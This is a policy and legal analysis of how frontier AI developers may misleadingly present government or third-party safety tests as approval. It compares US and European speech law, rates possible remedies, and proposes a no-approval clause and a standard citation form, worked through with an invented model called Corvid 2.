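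Unpublished reports are a bigger problem for this rule. After a classified CAISSI test, the developer would have nothing to link to, so the duty to link would become a ban on mentioning the test, and a court would probably judge it as one. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the developer state the version, the date and the risks covered instead of linking to a report.

### System cards and policy essays

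These predictions assume that the developer's statement is commercial speech, which the Court in *Central Hudson* described as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". A launch post clearly fits this description. A system card is harder to classify because it describes a product for sale but also reports research that other scientists use.

The closest Supreme Court case, from 1983, concerned pamphlets about condoms and venereal disease that a condom maker wanted to mail to households. The Court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech, even though they discussed public health, because of three facts taken together: the company conceded that they were advertisements, they mentioned its products, and it had an economic motive. A system card also names a product, and the developer has an economic motive to reassure customers, but the card doesn't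 look like an advertisement. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether it is commercial speech. If sales staff copied a sentence about UK AISI from the card into a presentation, that sentence would be commercial speech in the presentation.

In *Central Hudson*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that utilities have full First Amendment protection when they comment directly on public issues, but can't gain it for an advertisement by linking a product to a public debate. A developer's essay arguing that governments should spend more on testing would therefore usually have full protection, but adding that argument to a sales page doesn't give the rest of the page stronger protection.

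An essay that opposes regulation because "UK AISI's tests show our models are safe" falls somewhere between commercial and political speech. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike's press releases and letters defending its factory conditions were commercial speech, because Nike was a seller making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. The Nike case arose partly under the same unfair-competition law that Bonta is using against OpenAI.

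If a court gave system cards full protection, a state could still punish fraud, but it would generally have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A state would also find it harder to require developers to publish a card. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It decided that these reports weren't commercial speech and that the law made companies give opinions on controversial subjects. In March 2026, however, a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had challenged the law as compelled speech.

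A duty to state who tested a model, which version they tested and what they found is more like the training-data law, because it requires facts about a product. A duty to explain how dangerous the developer thinks its model is requires something closer to an opinion. California's requirement to describe the role of outside evaluators is therefore probably safer from challenge than its requirement to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk.

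### European law

European courts give advertisers less protection. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, protects commercial speech but lets governments restrict it where necessary, for example to protect other people's health or rights. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide discretion in commercial matters, and accepted in 1989 that they may sometimes prohibit even true statements.

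The EU's top court went further in 2012, when it upheld a rule that stopped German winegrowers from describing a low-acid wine as easily digestible. The court reasoned that even if the claim was true, it was incomplete because it left out the dangers of alcohol. By the same logic, an EU law could probably stop a developer from advertising a safety test without mentioning that the testers had broken the model's safeguards.

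A policy essay would have stronger protection in Europe too. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, whose courts had forbidden a researcher to say that food cooked in microwave ovens was dangerous. He was contributing to a debate about public health, so the Swiss government had much less discretion to restrict him.

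## Which remedies would work for frontier AI?

Courts would probably uphold a ban on false claims of approval and a requirement to put a short statement beside a true claim about a test. Either rule could still do little for buyers. The older rules on drugs, shares, cars and encryption products relied on institutions that frontier AI mostly lacks, so lawmakers who copied them might get a much weaker result.

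### What the older rules relied on

Rules against false claims of approval work best where a real approval exists. The FDA can stop a company from calling a cleared device "approved" because it approves other devices and can explain the difference. No authority in the United States or Britain is responsible for approving AI models. This makes "approved by CAISI" easy to prove false, but it also means readers have no real approval to compare a test with. "Tested by a government institute" is the most official-sounding claim a developer can truthfully make, so readers may take it to mean what "approved" means elsewhere.

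An article for company buyers in Raconteur, a British business publication, treats UK AISI's testing as an endorsement even though it tries to warn readers against doing so. It says that the institute's remit is narrow and that buyers remain liable for what goes wrong when they use a model, but also that the institute can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp and may filter the worst models out of procurement. UK AISI has said that it doesn't designate any system as safe and isn't responsible for release decisions. One article can't show how many buyers make the same mistake.

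New American laws will soon create more official-sounding phrases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes several laws on government-authorized private bodies that check AI systems. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets the state designate such bodies but doesn't require developers to use them. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be checked every six months by a body licensed through the Commerce Department.

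Under these laws, a developer could truthfully write that "a state-designated organisation verified our model". The state would have judged the organisation rather than the model, and the organisation might have checked only one narrow claim about the model. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check compliance with the part of the law that makes developers publish a safety framework, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A clean audit would therefore be good evidence about the company's procedures, but only indirect evidence about its models.

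Older rules also worked better when outsiders could look up the official result. Anyone can check a car's star rating or an encryption module's certificate number. METR's published reports let outsiders do the same for AI, but the US government's tests usually don't. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the government would test the three companies' models in classified environments. To challenge a claim about one of those tests, a regulator would have to get the results from the developer or from a colleague with a security clearance.

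Frontier models also change much faster than drugs or cars. OpenAI released a second model under the name GPT-5.6 Sol four weeks after the first went on general sale. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic audit takes several weeks to a few months, so an auditor who started on launch day might have finished after ChatGPT users had moved to a different model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to one version in one defined use, and never to a developer, model family or brand. That is the right principle, but nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be before a tester must test again.

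The same model can perform very differently from one test to the next. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which the testers raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that budget, not as the limit of the model's ability. If a developer advertised that "testers found no dangerous hacking ability" without mentioning the budget, the reason could be that the budget was too small.

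Older rules had an enforcer that was required to act and independent enough to do so. The US testing centre knows most about its own tests, but it's badly placed to correct an American developer. NIST describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials work at the White House and report to two presidential advisers. The FTC and state attorneys general are better placed to act, though they may not have the test results.

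A certification mark needs an owner with a published standard. No frontier AI evaluator has published a standard that would support a verdict on a model's safety, and publishing one too early could do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. A poorly designed standard can contribute to this, because an auditor can comply with it without achieving its purpose. A mark for AI models based on such a standard would spread the false assurance further, since few people who see a logo read the standard behind it.

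### Which remedy catches which misstatement

The table rates seven remedies against the eight ways of making a test look like approval. "Strong" means the remedy would probably prevent or correct the claim with evidence that someone could realistically get. "Partial" means success depends on proving what readers believed, on a public report, or on a tester's willingness to speak. "Weak" means the remedy would usually miss the claim. The ratings are judgements and assume good drafting. The certification column also assumes an evaluator with a sound standard, which doesn't exist yet.

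| Misstatement | Deception law | False-approval ban | No-approval clause | Required wording | Certification mark | Contract | Public correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a test that did not happen | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Turning "tested" into "approved" | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Widening the scope | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
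| Citing a different version | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Quoting only the good findings | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Hiding a tie | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Treating silence as clearance | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Borrowing a method's name | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong |

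No single remedy is strong in more than four rows. A ban on false claims of approval, like the one in EU and British consumer law, is strong in only one row, but it's worth having because it's easy to apply.

The rating for correcting an invented test is too high for governments. METR could write that it had never tested the model. But when Evolv claimed that a British security body had tested its scanner, the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny it. A secret testing programme has some reason to respond this way, because if it denied only false claims, its silence about the others would soon reveal which models it had tested. A public list of tested models would solve the problem.

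A tester may also not know enough to correct a developer that cites its test for the wrong version of a model. METR, for example, wrote its report before OpenAI reused the name GPT-5.6 Sol. A contract can bar the developer from citing the test for a changed model unless the tester agrees that the finding still holds. The simplest rule would count any further training as a change. This would sometimes include trivial changes, but the developer could still cite the test if it named the old version.

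Quoting only the good findings is the hardest practice to stop. Deception law can cover an omission, as it did in the Evolv case, but the FTC has to find out what the company omitted. Required wording helps somewhat, although a developer told to mention "limits" could choose a harmless one. A contract is the only strong remedy, because it can bar the developer from citing the test unless the tester's full report is public and the developer's summary includes the most serious weakness.

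Current contracts seem to protect the developer much more than the reader. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with testers, who need the company's written approval before publishing. The agreements treat the tester's own work, the terms of the agreement, and findings from unreleased model versions as confidential. If OpenAI presented a test of an early version as a test of the finished product, the facts needed to correct that claim would therefore still be confidential after launch. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but by then customers would probably have moved to a newer model.

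The published excerpts of OpenAI's agreements with testers don't limit how it may describe their findings, though the full agreements might. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its own summary of an audit along with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This would have caught the gaps in OpenAI's paragraph about METR. The statement should use words like "fair summary of our report", because "METR confirms" alone could look like an endorsement of the model.

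Contracts do less to expose hidden ties, because the tester shares the tie. Neither Evolv nor the university centre that tested its scanner told customers about the fee. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and says it never makes payment depend on the results, but some testers decline the money. If a system card doesn't mention payment, readers can't tell which testers were paid. Deception law and required wording are stronger here because they don't depend on either party volunteering the information.

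Rules against implied endorsement need a separate clause on an evaluator's silence. "CAISI raised no objection" can be literally true, so a regulator using deception law would have to prove what readers took it to mean. Securities law avoids this difficulty by prohibiting claims that the SEC's silence means approval, and an AI law could do the same.

### A model clause and a citation form

A no-approval clause for AI could read:

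> A developer or seller promoting an AI model may not state or imply that a public authority has approved, certified or cleared the model, or found it safe, unless the authority has made that decision under a legal power to do so. Developers and sellers may not present any of the following as approval or as proof that a model is safe: a test, an agreement or pledge, a registration or filing, compliance with a law, praise from an official, an authority's failure to object, or someone else's use of an authority's test method. They may state that an authority tested a model if this is true and the statement includes the standard citation. This clause applies whether the audience is consumers, businesses or investors.

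The second paragraph combines the securities rule on silence with the tobacco law's ban on suggesting that compliance makes a product safe. It includes the word "pledge" because of a voluntary safety pact under which President Trump asked leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing." According to ABC News, the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had joined the pact, and readers might assume that someone was checking its compliance.

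The third paragraph follows the milder rule for investment advisers. The fourth also covers statements to people other than consumers, which the tobacco clause does not. The word "promoting" limits the rule to exclude journalists, researchers and most policy essays by developers, and so avoids the objection that nearly defeated the tobacco clause. The rule doesn't cover private testers such as METR, but they can write similar limits into their contracts.

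OpenAI's playbook already recommends that evaluators report most of the information in the citation form's six fields, including the exact system they tested, the budget and the safeguards. But this advice covers the evaluator's report, and customers mostly read the launch post.

To see how the form works, suppose CAISSI tested Corvid 2, the invented model from earlier examples, in October 2026 under a classified process. The centre received an early version with its safeguards off, tested only the model's hacking ability and published nothing. The developer then trained the model further and launched it in November with the statement "CAISSI rigorously tested Corvid 2 for safety before launch and raised no concerns."

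| Field | What the developer has to state | The Corvid 2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Who ran the test, and whose method they used if it wasn't their own | CAISSI |
| Version | The exact version, whether its safeguards were on, and whether it differs from the one on sale | An early version with safeguards off; the developer changed it before launch |
| Date | Month and year | October 2026 |
| Risks covered | Each risk by name | Hacking ability |
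| Limits | The most serious weakness found, any payment or right to edit the report, and whether the tester approves models | CAISSI has published no results and doesn't approve models |
| Report link | A link to the tester's own report, or a statement that there isn't one | No report |

The launch line violates the second paragraph of the clause because it presents the lack of objections as a sign that Corvid 2 is safe. It also fails the citation requirement, since it says "for safety" without naming the one risk CAISSI tested, and "Corvid 2" without saying that CAISSI tested an earlier version. A compliant version might read: "CAISSI tested an early version of Corvid 2, with its safeguards off, for hacking ability in October 2026. We changed the model before launch. CAISSI has published no results and does not approve models."

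The new version is 21 words longer. That is fine on a web page, but it may be too long for a short advertisement, where the developer would have to leave out any mention of the test. It is also much less impressive, because the original contained very little that a customer could rely on.

Customers still couldn't check the new wording, so the centre should publish a list with one line for each test, giving the developer, the version, the date and the risks covered. In May it had completed only about 40 evaluations, so the list would have been short. If nondisclosure terms prevent a developer from giving the version or the date, the law should let the developer say so. Otherwise the citation rule would ban the developer from mentioning the test, which would be harder to defend in court.

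The same form can describe tests of a company rather than a model. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues list four things the public might learn from such an arrangement: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The bare statement would probably mislead the most, because "independent experts work inside our company" sounds excellent but includes no findings.

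They recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with the evaluators in control of the text. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. A developer might summarize METR's first assessment of this kind as "METR has reviewed our internal safety systems". A full report would explain that one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

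### Objections

Older bans on advertising approval applied to companies that had to be checked. A drug maker had to submit its drugs to the FDA even when it couldn't mention the result, but a frontier developer can refuse most outside tests. Charnock and colleagues quote developers' loose promises about outside testing. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for working with third parties "when available and feasible". If developers couldn't use a test in their marketing, some might stop volunteering for tests. Governments would then lose their early warnings, which matter more than the accuracy of a launch post.

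This is a serious objection to a complete ban on naming testers, but a much weaker one to the clause above, which lets developers cite a test as long as they describe it properly. Developers also have reasons to take part that don't depend on advertising. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* attributes "concrete improvements in our systems" to the company's work with the American and British testers. This wording is also a good example of how to take credit for a test, because it suggests that the testers found something to fix, not that they were satisfied.

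A developer whose safeguards failed a test would have to disclose the failure when citing the test, so it might prefer to write nothing. Developers that admitted weaknesses could then look worse than rivals that hadn't let anyone test their models. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring some testing whatever developers advertise, as Illinois will. Public bodies can also help by refusing to buy untested models for sensitive uses, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Neither measure would make an honest developer's launch post more flattering, but rivals could no longer avoid bad news just by refusing to be tested.

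The citation form asks for the subject of a test, not its contents, which addresses the related objection that requiring more detail might expose the test itself. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators explain what a test is for and which kind of user it represents, since an ordinary customer and a determined attacker may get very different results from the same model. A developer could disclose both without revealing any test questions. Disclosing the most serious weakness is harder, but the developer should be able to write that testers "got past the safeguards" without explaining how.

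Readers may also ignore the new wording, as they mostly ignored the notice on dietary supplements. Plain statements about a gap in the evidence worked better in experiments, and most of the citation form consists of such statements, including "we changed the model before launch" and "the testers got past the safeguards". The sentence "CAISSI does not approve models" is closer to the supplement notice and may well fail on its own. Researchers should test the whole form on company buyers before any legislature requires it. If the wording doesn't change what readers believe, lawmakers should drop it, since a useless disclaimer can still make a misleading launch post look responsible.

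The praise may come from the government itself. When the testing centre compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". According to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*, the centre's report described its results as preliminary and stated that including a model implied no recommendation or endorsement. Both statements came from the Commerce Department, and an American developer would have an obvious reason to quote Lutnick's. Praise for national companies also fits the centre's mission, which NIST describes as including ensuring American dominance of international standards.

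The clause only partly solves this problem. A developer could still accurately quote Lutnick, but couldn't present the quotation as proof that its model was safe. The clause doesn't stop ministers from speaking, and in the United States a rule against accurately quoting them would probably be unconstitutional. The better solution is to make the testers harder to overrule by giving the centre a legal duty to publish the basic facts of each test and correct false claims about it. ABC News reports that some people think moving the centre closer to the President could bring it more prominence and money. They may be right about the money, but a tester that needs the White House's goodwill is less likely to contradict a company that the White House is praising.

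### Who would enforce each remedy, and at what cost

| Remedy | Who would enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deception law | The FTC and state attorneys general | Long investigations, and surveys of what readers believe |
| False-approval ban | Consumer regulators in Britain and the EU; a general American version would need a new law | Low, because nobody has to prove what readers believed |
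| No-approval clause | The FTC or state attorneys general, after new legislation | Passing the law, then mostly warning letters |
| Required wording | The same bodies | An experiment to find wording that works, and a public list of government tests |
| Certification mark | The evaluator that owns the mark | A published standard, and a new audit for each changed version |
| Contract | The tester | Legal fees and the risk of losing access to later models |
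| Public correction | The tester or the government body | Staff time and the same risk to access |

A certification mark would be the most expensive remedy. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that the next level costs $1 million or more. OpenAI released four versions of its flagship model between July and November 2026, counting the August change to GPT-5.6 Sol. Basic audits of all four would have cost about $1.2 million to $2.4 million. The larger figure is about 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A shortage of qualified auditors would be a bigger constraint than money. So would time, because each audit would have to finish before the next version arrived.

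Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. If a misleading claim brings in extra profit $G$, and the developer expects a fine $F$ with probability $p$, the fine deters the claim only if

$$pF>G$$

The maximum penalty under California's frontier AI law is $1 million. If a developer had a one-in-ten chance of paying it, the developer would profit on average from any claim that earned it more than $100,000, and a single contract with a bank could be worth more than that. The British maximum for a developer with $20 billion in turnover is $2 billion, which at the same odds would deter any claim worth less than $200 million.

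Like larger fines, a fast correction can change this calculation. It reduces $G$ because the developer loses the benefit of the claim while the model is still new. Under a no-approval clause, a state attorney general could quickly send public warning letters like the FDA's, because they would only have to compare the launch post with the clause and the citation form. Checking the Corvid 2 line would take a few minutes and wouldn't require access to classified results.
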